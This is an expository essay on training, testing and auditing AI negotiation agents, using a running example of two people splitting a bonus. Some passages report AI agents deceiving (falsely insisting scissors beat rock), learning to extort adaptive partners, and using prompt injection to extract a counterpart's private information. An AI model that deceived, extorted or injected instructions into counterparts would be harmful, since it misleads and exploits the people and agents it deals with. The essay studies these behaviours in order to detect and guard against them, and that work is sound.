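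Training on outcomes tends to make models firmer in both what they write and what they accept. Liu and colleagues' buyer agent at first offered nearly its whole budget. Within 12 rounds of training it had learned to open low, and by the 20th its opening offers were so low that talks deadlocked. It then learned to argue for its low offers, and its reward started rising again. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes a similar change in small models. Phrases such as "final offer" and "non-negotiable" went from 3% to 23% of messages in a sales task and from 2% to 43% in a job interview, usually in courteous language. But an agent that learned to write "final offer" because the phrase was rewarded may still concede after writing it, and counterparts will learn to ignore the phrase.

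These rewards also encourage inflated claims by the agent. In a tournament that Bergemann and colleagues ran among larger models, o3 opened as a seller at three times its cost, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It conceded faster than any other seller, but still won 77% of the surplus and closed 96% of possible deals. After training at the higher of two main learning rates, Tabacof and Joglekar's largest seller named contract terms in its first message in 99.7% of negotiations. Before training, none of their sellers did so in more than 26%. Those opening terms would have earned the seller a score of 0.757 out of 1 if the buyer had accepted them unchanged, 0.135 more than the deals it reached. Opening high is profitable when counterparts concede from wherever the talks begin, so developers who train on profit alone will produce the kind of agents that Ana's agent has to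 resist.

### Who the agent practises with

The results also depend on which partner the agent trains with. When two copies of a model learn together, they can develop a private convention. Copies of Ana's agent might learn that whoever writes first gets $60, agree within two messages every time, and earn high scores. Ben's agent comes from another developer and wasn't trained on this convention, so the talks could fail immediately. Stastny and colleagues saw this kind of failure when they paired agents from separate training runs. Lewis and colleagues kept their practice partner fixed because, when both agents learned, their messages drifted away from human language.

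A fixed partner avoids the drift, but the agent may learn that partner's particular weaknesses, as Lewis and colleagues' agent did. Tabacof and Joglekar checked for this by training their sellers against two OpenAI models and testing them against a newer OpenAI model and Claude Sonnet 5. When they trained their smallest seller at ten times the usual learning rate, its average score rose, but mostly because it did better against the OpenAI buyer. It also leaked fragments of its commands into 92% of its messages. They used only one test buyer from each company, so they can't tell whether the model family or the particular model made the difference. Still, the average score alone would not have shown the problem.

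In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), an agent trained only on isolated negotiations found far fewer trading partners once it entered a market where other agents competed for the same scarce demand. A version trained among rivals avoided this drop but failed because the inputs it received in use didn't match those it had seen in training.

Training against varied opponents can produce cooperation that nobody rewarded. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small models on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each model played half its games against another learner and half against simple programs with randomly chosen strategies, and the models learned to cooperate. They defected when they trained only against another learner, or when the researchers told them whom they were facing.

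The researchers examined the steps of the process separately to see why. Varied opponents forced a model to work out during the game whom it was playing and to adapt. The researchers then froze one of these adaptive models and trained a new one against it, and the new one learned to extort it, pushing it to cooperate on unfair terms. When two extorting models trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. These models played a two-move game without language, so the result may not carry over to bargaining. But the extortion result is a warning for any delegate that adapts to its counterpart, because a firm could train an agent specifically to exploit that adaptation.

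### Partners that learn

Opponent-shaping methods exploit the fact that the other side learns. A shaper chooses its actions partly for their effect on what its partner will do later, whereas an ordinary learner treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment.

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested whether one agent can steer how another learns, using a small language model, Gemma 2 2B. One agent, the shaper, played five 20-round games in a row against a partner that updated after each game, while the shaper updated only after all five. In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners settled on mutual defection, but the shaper steered its partner into exploitable play. In games where both sides gain by coordinating, shaping helped both. A provider that retrains its delegate on recent negotiations faces a similar risk of exploitation,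 because a large firm could refuse reasonable offers this month so that the delegate concedes more next month.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, used shaping to make an agent harder to exploit. Ordinary training strengthens a choice according to how much better than average the agent did afterwards, a quantity called its advantage. Their method, Advantage Alignment, adds a second term:

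own advantage + weight × (partner's advantage now) × (own advantages so far, recent ones counting most)

The second term strengthens choices that help the partner when the partner has recently treated the agent well. Its sign flips when the recent treatment was bad, so it then strengthens choices that hurt the partner. The agent therefore learns a form of reciprocity without anyone writing a rule for it.

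In one test game, two players repeatedly divide ten coins. Each player has a private rock-paper-scissors hand, and the two hands determine which player gets 10 points per coin and which gets 1. The players exchange messages, then each request a number of coins. If the requests total more than ten, the game scales them down in proportion. The table shows average points per round for three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model.

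| Agent's training | Score against a copy of itself | Score against the greedy agent | Greedy agent's score against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only (greedy) | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Both players' rewards added together | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The agent trained on the joint reward does best when paired with a copy of itself, but a greedy counterpart takes almost everything from it and loses nothing by being greedy. A greedy counterpart earns 30.0 points against the Advantage Alignment agent, well below the 41.6 that a copy of that agent earns.

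Piche and colleagues also froze an agent and trained a new one to earn as much as possible against it, which the negotiation tournaments don't do. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with little reasoning, the new agent learned to take more and more, sometimes by falsely insisting that scissors beat rock. Against the Advantage Alignment agent, it ended up cooperating because no other strategy earned more.

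The method isn't reliable yet. Two of eight training runs still produced greedy agents, and all three attempts with another model family, Olmo, broke down. In a second splitting game, scores fell to the level of greedy agents when the agent no longer practised against older versions of itself. The training also needs the partner's rewards, which a developer has in a simulation but not when dealing with real customers.

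An agent with these habits could also mistake honest disagreement for greed. In the coin game, the best plan for both players is to give each coin to whoever values it more, so a player who takes coins the other values more is plainly being greedy. Ana and Ben have no such shared standard, so the agent could treat Ben's sincere $60 as an attack and retaliate. The norm-adaptive policies of Stastny and colleagues address that problem, but none of the shaping studies uses them.

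### A penalty for rewarding inflated claims

The rule that Ben should never profit by claiming more than Ana's fair point could also go directly into a reward. The developer would run each practice negotiation in matched versions, with the same facts and evidence, so that only the size of Ben's claim differs. Let *B*(*d*) be Ben's average payoff when his agent demands *d* dollars. For a demand above $50, Ana's agent would score:

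Ana's average payoff − *λ* × (the amount, if any, by which *B*(*d*) exceeds *B*(50))

The number *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. If *λ* is 1, the agent loses a dollar of score for every dollar Ben gains by exaggerating. The table applies this to final demands of $60 and $80, assuming Ben can get an equal split if he asks for it.

| Policy | Score at $60 | Score at $80 |
|---|---|---|
| Always accept | $30.00 | −$10.00 |
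| Always refuse | $0 | $0 |
| Accept 82% and 59% of the time | $32.80 | $11.80 |

The randomised policy scores highest, so training on this score could lead an agent to adopt that policy without anyone programming the formula. If the weight *λ* were below two-thirds, the agent would score highest by always accepting $60.

The program must also average Ben's payoffs before it applies the penalty. If it fined the agent $10 each time it accepted a $60 demand, the best policy would be to accept every time, or never if *λ* were above 4, so the agent would have no reason to randomise. Averaging takes many practice runs. Distinguishing an 82% acceptance rate from 90% would take several hundred attempts per starting position, but Bergemann and colleagues used eight.

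The penalty shouldn't apply to every increase in Ben's payoff. If his larger claim comes with a timesheet that corrects an error, the facts have changed and the two versions no longer match. If he asks to have his name first and Ana doesn't care, he gains without taking anything from her, so the penalty should cover only gains that come out of her share. The practice partners should include both opportunists that learn and sincere partners that never move from $60. Without the sincere ones, the agent will get no practice at saving deals with people like Ben. Ana's fair point is an input to the reward, so the reward, like the acceptance formula, can't stop a developer from choosing an immoderate one.

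None of the training experiments described above includes such a penalty. Advantage Alignment comes closest, but it responds to how well each side is doing and doesn't compare a modest claim with an inflated one. For a single sum like Ana and Ben's bonus, a developer could skip the training and write the acceptance rule into the pricing code. The penalty would be more useful for contracts with many terms, where nobody can list every possible demand in advance. However, it is also harder there to construct two versions that differ only in how much the counterpart claims.

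## Auditing a delegate's concessions

The matched negotiations that could train an agent could also test a finished one. A tester keeps the facts of the dispute fixed, varies only the share that the counterpart claims as fair, and plots the counterpart's average payoff against the claim. If exaggerating doesn't benefit the counterpart, the curve never rises above what the agent's own fair point gives the counterpart. For Ana's agent, that maximum is $50. An outside examiner can run the test without knowing how the developer built the agent.

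### Varying only the claim

Suppose the tester plays Ben's side and claims $50, $60 and $80 in turn. One version of Ana's agent offers to split the difference between $50 and the claim, and the tester accepts. Another version treats the claim as a final demand of *d* dollars and accepts it with probability just under 50/*d*, the rule derived from the theory.

| Ben's claim | Ben's payoff, splitting the difference | Ben's average payoff, randomised acceptance | Runs needed to confirm the randomised policy |
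|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $50 | $50 (always accepts) | |
| $60 | $55 | $49.20 (accepts 82%) | about 5,000 |
| $80 | $65 | $47.20 (accepts 59%) | about 1,200 |

Splitting the difference fails after three conversations. Ana could find this out by taking Ben's role and negotiating against her own agent. This is worth doing because users in Project Deal didn't seem to notice when a weaker agent got them worse prices.

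Passing the randomised policy takes many more runs. Each run at $60 pays Ben either $60 or nothing, so his average over 100 runs has a standard error of about $2.30, while the policy keeps his expected payoff only 80 cents below the $50 ceiling. A sound agent would therefore appear to pay Ben more than $50 in roughly a third of 100-run tests. An agent that accepts 86% of the time pays him $51.60 on average, but would appear to pay less than $50 in nearly a quarter of such tests. With the run counts in the table, a sound agent has an 80% chance of passing, and an agent exactly at the ceiling has a 5% chance. A tester who tries many claims needs a stricter threshold, because at least one claim will probably look bad by chance.

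Ana's developer could make the agent easier to check by staying further below the limit. If the agent accepts $60 demands 75% of the time, about 140 runs are enough, but Ana loses another $2.80 on average when the demand is sincere. Reading the code is easier if a formula sets the price, as in the freight broker that Nguyen and colleagues designed. The examiner can see the acceptance rate in the program and needs test runs only to check that the agent's messages and commitments match the program.

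Keeping the facts fixed is hard because the same fact may not support every claim. Ben working 60% of the hours is a reason to give him $60 but not $80, so an agent that resists the higher claim may just be rejecting a bad argument. The tester could put several facts in the file for every run, such as that Ben worked 60% of the hours and wrote 80% of the final text, and have Ben cite the one that best supports each claim. The tester also has to run the talks to the end, because Ben may lose nothing from a failed demand if he can come back and ask for $50.

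The test takes the agent's fair point as given. An agent that thinks Ana deserves $80 could pass while holding Ben to $20 whatever he claims. To check for this, the tester can give the same model the same file, without instructions about fairness, and tell it that it represents Ben. If the model argues for $50 for Ana when it represents her and $60 for Ben when it represents him, it is choosing its principle to suit its client.

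### Searching for the best attack

A tester with a script will find only the weaknesses the script covers. If Ana's agent gives up $5 after the third refusal, a tester who states each claim once will miss it. An auditor can instead freeze the agent and train an opponent to earn as much as possible against it, as Piche and colleagues did with their own agents. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) explains why this is feasible in large games. Once one player's policy is fixed, the other faces an ordinary single-player problem, and standard reinforcement learning can look for the best strategy. A perfect search would end with Ben claiming all $100 and getting $75 against the agent that splits the difference, and claiming $50 against the randomised agent.

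That paper studies zero-sum games, where the opponent's gain is the agent's loss. In bargaining, the trained opponent might earn more by finding a trade that suits both sides, so the examiner has to check whether Ana lost anything.

The method has exposed weaknesses in bargaining programs. Chang (2020), in *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks against several kinds of programmed negotiator. The networks learned to exploit the ones that concede on a time schedule. They learned to cooperate with some programs that respond to the other side's behaviour, though they sometimes forced a fairer result with threats that weren't credible.

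An unsuccessful search proves less than a successful one, because a better-trained opponent might still find a weakness. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) reports a search of this kind on SearchBot, a program that plays the seven-player strategy game Diplomacy. The researchers trained a second program to imitate SearchBot's games and attacked the imitation. Their opponent scored at least 42% against it, while an equal share among seven players is 14.3%. They think SearchBot is almost certainly less exploitable than the imitation, but they can't tell from this attack by how much. An examiner who can't query a company's delegate millions of times would have the same difficulty.

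Some examiners will have only records of past negotiations. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests what can be learned from 500 to 2,000 recorded games in which two players divide a pool of items, and notes that so few games are very unlikely to cover every strategy. If no counterpart refused three times in a row, the records can't show what Ana's agent does after the third refusal.

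It also helps to attack the delegate with more than one model, because a test with a single opponent can't show which models push their counterparts into deals beyond the counterparts' own limits. Bergemann and colleagues had every model in their tournament play every other in both roles, and they point out that this reveals which ones do.

### Changing the voice and counting lost deals

Another test keeps the offers and evidence the same and changes how the counterpart presents them. The tester could write the $60 demand politely, angrily or pitifully, or attribute it to a person, a company or an AI. Ana's agent should respond the same way each time unless she has instructed it otherwise. If the agent randomises, the tester can use the same random draw for both versions of a message. A different decision must then come from the wording or from other randomness in the model, and the test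 needs far fewer runs.

The counterpart here should follow a fixed program, like the simulator Zhang and colleagues built, so that an angrier message can't also bring a tougher offer.

An agent that refuses everything above $50 passes all of these tests. Ben gets $50 if he claims $50 and nothing if he claims more, no trained opponent can do better, and tone makes no difference. The examiner therefore also has to count the deals the agent loses with sincere counterparts. If Ben's agent sincerely makes a final demand of $60, this agent earns Ana nothing. An agent that accepts as often as the limit allows would earn her $33.33, and the randomised agent comes within about 50 cents of that.

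A result from Liu and colleagues shows why both numbers matter. Against the begging seller, their trained buyer kept 69.9% of the possible saving, far more than any frontier model they tested, and went over budget in only 0.2% of negotiations, down from 7.8% before training. But it closed only 76.6% of its negotiations, fewer than the frontier models did. To judge the buyer, an examiner would need to know how many of the failed talks involved a seller who really couldn't go lower.

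### What a log can prove

Checking what an agent did for Ana in an actual negotiation requires a record, because tests show only how it behaves with testers. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) proposes a way to produce one for agents that use Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google announced in 2025 that lets agents with different owners find each other, delegate tasks and negotiate. More than 150 organisations have adopted A2A. It determines how messages travel between agents but places no conditions on the deals they reach.

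Albayaydh and Zhao place a checking program between the two agents. Each offer must state its turn number, the proposed shares and the deadline, and each acceptance must refer to a specific offer. The program logs everything and sends back messages that break a rule, such as one that tries to move the deadline. It also flags as a possible mistake any offer that is worse for its sender than the sender's previous one, which would include nearly every ordinary concession. A related rule, more useful for an audit, requires an agent to give a reason code if it worsens its own terms twice in a row. If Ana's agent went from $50 to $48 to $46, an examiner could see whether its stated reason was new evidence or just another refusal.

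The system was tested on a negotiation over 100 units each of two goods. One agent valued the first good twice as much as the second, and the other had the opposite preferences. Splitting both goods evenly produces 75% of the best possible total value, while giving each agent all of its preferred good produces 100%. Each of two Llama models negotiated against itself 30 times in each condition.

| Model and message rules | Deals reached | Share of best total, in deals | Standard deviation (points) |
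|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, free text | 90.0% | 75.3% | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed format | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed format and checks | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout, free text | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout, fixed format | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout, fixed format and checks | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 |

The fixed format seems to have helped Scout find better trades, but the checks barely changed either model's average. Albayaydh and Zhao emphasise that the checks made outcomes more consistent for both models. The evidence is decent for the 8B model, but the change for Scout is small enough to be chance. Both models are also weak by current standards.

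The researchers also had trouble counting agreements. An earlier run had put the 8B model's success rate with free text at 70%, because the program that detected agreements missed some. A new run with a corrected program gave 90%. When the researchers read the three remaining failures, they found that two were real agreements, one of which the program had missed because neither agent used the word "ACCEPT". An error like this could reverse the verdict on Ana's agent. If the program missed one agreement in 20, an agent that accepted 86% of $60 demands would seem to pay Ben $49.02 on average and would pass, though it actually pays him $51.60. Bergemann and colleagues avoid the problem by having agents make binding offers through separate commands.

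The researchers also couldn't work out how good the two recovered agreements were, because their log didn't record which preferences the agents had in each run. A useful log for Ana's agent would therefore include the messages, her limit, the fair point and the evidence the agent relied on.

In a second experiment, good outcomes hid a flaw in one model's bidding. Three agents made sealed bids for an item, and the highest bidder won but paid only the second-highest bid. Under this rule, a bidder does best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to it. Both models gave the item to the right bidder in all 30 auctions. Scout's winning bid was exactly its value of 90 every time, but the 8B model's bids ranged from 75 to 100 and matched its value only once. The high bids did no harm in these auctions, but against a rival who bid 95, a bid of 100 would have won the item at a loss.

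A concession log of a hundred deals at $50 doesn't show what Ana's agent would have done if Ben had claimed $80. A provider with thousands of logs could check whether counterparties who claimed more also received more, but the ones who claimed more may have had better evidence. An auditor can use a complete log to establish what the agent offered, whether it stayed within Ana's limit and whether it revealed that limit. But someone has to vary the claim on purpose to find out whether exaggerating gets a counterparty a better deal.

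However, a log can prove that an individual refusal was random if Ana's agent commits in advance to a coded number from 0 to 99, as bidders commit to their bids in Albayaydh and Zhao's auction format. But if the agent alone chose the number, it could always choose one that let it accept. Ben's agent can't be trusted to choose it either, because once it has demanded $60, both sides would prefer a draw that leads to a deal. The marketplace could supply a second number after Ana's agent has committed to the first. The last two digits of their sum would be the draw, and the agent would accept a $60 demand if the draw was below 82. An examiner could then check every decision without sampling error.

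The agent's written explanation for a concession is weaker evidence. *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that learned to write down its beliefs about the other side's priorities alongside each move. The reported beliefs stayed fairly accurate after training, but their link to the model's moves was less well preserved. Ana's agent could likewise write that Ben cares most about having his name first, then offer him money for some other reason. An examiner can test the link by editing the recorded belief and checking whether the next offer changes.

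Albayaydh and Zhao acknowledge that their checks can't catch manipulative language that breaks no rule. They also warn that a company could change how its agent negotiates by replacing the underlying model, and the protocol would show no sign of the change. A test result therefore applies to one version of an agent, and the examiner has to repeat the tests after an update.

### Letting a marketplace influence the choice of agent

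A user may still prefer an aggressive agent that earns more to one that has passed these tests. *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, a May 2026 position paper by Madmon and Tennenholtz, treats the choice of agent as a game that users play before negotiation starts. Each user picks the best agent given what the others pick, and all of them can end up worse off.

In one example, two parties to a contract each choose between a cheap model and an expensive one, and the second party can add a tool that looks up market prices. Both choose the cheap model, the second adds the tool, and each gets a payoff of 3.90. With expensive models and no tool, they would have got 3.91 and 4.23. If a platform bans the tool, both still choose cheap models, but the first party gets 4.62 and the second gets 3.85. The ban raises the total payoff from 7.80 to 8.47 but leaves the second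 party slightly worse off.

Madmon and Tennenholtz want platforms to act as mediators that steer users' choice of models. They tested the idea on data from an existing benchmark, which gave average payoffs for 13 models bargaining with one another in dozens of settings. Without intervention, the two sides would choose Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the platform allowed only Gemini models other than Gemini 1.5 Flash, the two sides' combined payoff would rise by about 11%. If 1.5 Flash were also allowed, both sides might choose it and do worse than with no restriction. Recommending pairs of models and giving vouchers to users who follow the recommendation would raise the combined payoff by about 30%, and the vouchers would cost roughly a third of that gain.

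These models are old, but the approach would work with newer data. A more serious problem for Ana is that the combined payoff is a poor measure of her agent's quality. An agent that accepts every demand from Ben's side always produces the full $100, so a platform that looked only at the total would readily recommend it. Madmon and Tennenholtz say a mediator could aim for fairness or for the largest product of payoffs instead. A marketplace could also require agents to pass the claim test before trading. Either way, a platform that sells its own models has an interest in which ones it allows.

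Mediation could help more directly with honest disagreement. In another of their examples, two parties need to use the same communication format but prefer different ones, so the mediator tosses a coin and recommends one format to both. A marketplace could choose between norms of fairness in the same way, such as an equal split and a split by hours. If either Ana or Ben followed the recommendation, the other could not gain by ignoring it, because they would then fail to agree.

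Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that some markets may correct themselves and that a clumsy intervention could make things worse. Mediation can also leave people who do well without it worse off. Ben might fairly object if a marketplace had decided in advance that hours never count.

### Mandates and the duties of human agents

Developers have begun to look at how human representatives handle these questions. In October 2026, the Financial Times reported on Anthropic's consultation with law firms. According to 凤凰网, the company is working on "negotiation norms" for models that meet other models with conflicting goals. The information came from people familiar with the work, and Anthropic declined to comment. The norms could still change or be abandoned.

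In *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish article on the same report, Colliander (2026) compares the signed user document that Anthropic has explored to a power of attorney. Such a document could establish that Ana's agent may bind her and that she consented to randomised refusals, but not how the agent will bargain. In Project Swap, half of the agents had instructions to be ruthless and the other half to also help everyone get a book they liked. Colliander reports that the ruthless ones did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while moving from Anthropic's cheapest model to the stronger Opus had six times the effect. An examiner who reads the mandate but doesn't test the model will miss most of what determines the result.

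Under the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most US states have adopted in some form, a lawyer's client decides whether to settle. The lawyer must promptly pass on a settlement offer unless the client has already said that it would be acceptable or unacceptable, or has authorised the lawyer to decide. If Ana had approved anything from $45 upwards, the same rules would let her agent accept $45 without asking her. They would also bar the agent from refusing $40 to protect other users of the same model, unless she had agreed to that beforehand.

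Lawyers' rules on honesty would suit a delegate too. A lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of material fact to the other side, but the official comment says that statements about what settlement a party would accept ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact. An agent held to this standard could say that Ana wants $50 when she would take $40, but it could not invent another job offer for her.

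Colliander notes that Anthropic compares AI agents to American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price, and to brokers and advisers who must pass licensing exams. Anthropic's researchers suggest that AI agents may need similar certification and a test of whether they have understood their clients. The book rankings in Project Swap were a simple version of that test. Before her agent sees Ben's first offer, Ana could similarly rank a few possible results, such as $40 today, $50 after a quarrel with him, and no bonus at all.

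What an AI company owes its users is still unsettled. 凤凰网 cites Anthropic's conclusion from April 2026 that the policy and legal frameworks for AI models that make deals on people's behalf don't yet exist. The comparison with lawyers is also limited, because a lawyer's main duty is to the client. Some of the cooperative agents in Project Swap knowingly took books their users had ranked lower so that everyone would get one. A human agent would need the client's permission to give up the client's advantage like that.

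### Publishing the policy but not the limit

Randomised refusals deter only counterparts that know about them, so Ana's agent has a reason to publish its rule, but it also has to keep her reservation value secret. These aims are largely compatible, because the published rule needs only the fair point and the acceptance rate for each demand, and Ana's limit appears in neither. If she would rather lose the bonus than take less than $25, her agent privately refuses every demand above $75, although the published rule would accept some of them. These extra refusals only lower what Ben can expect from a high claim, so the deterrent still works. Secret leniency towards users who need the money is more dangerous, because the deterrent works only if such exceptions are rare. An examiner should count them, even if the provider doesn't reveal which users they cover.

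Publishing the fair point can also cost Ana money. If Ben would have asked for only $45, he now learns that Ana's agent would give him $50 without an argument. Ana may lose $5 in such cases, but in return she faces fewer inflated claims.

Some policies, such as conceding on a fixed schedule, are unsafe to publish because a counterpart that reads the schedule will wait for the later concessions. Best-response search, which trains an opponent against the agent, is a good way to identify these policies because the opponent can learn the schedule without reading it if it trains for long enough. A policy that depends on secrecy will also become less secure as the agent negotiates with more people.

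The limit itself needs stronger protection. 凤凰网 reports that an agent in negotiations studied by Vaccaro and colleagues used hidden instructions to try to trick its counterpart into revealing private information, a technique called prompt injection. Ana's limit is safer in a separate pricing program than in the model that reads Ben's messages, because that model can't reveal a number it has never received.

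A signed mandate creates a similar risk if it contains the limit and the agent has to show the mandate to prove its authority. The provider could split the document. The open part would name Ana, confirm that her agent can bind her and state the published rule. The agent would combine the limit with a long random string and send only the coded result. If the string were left out, Ben's agent could encode every amount from $0 to $100 and see which one matched. After a dispute, Ana could give an examiner the limit and the string, and the examiner could confirm that nobody had changed the limit since the talks began.
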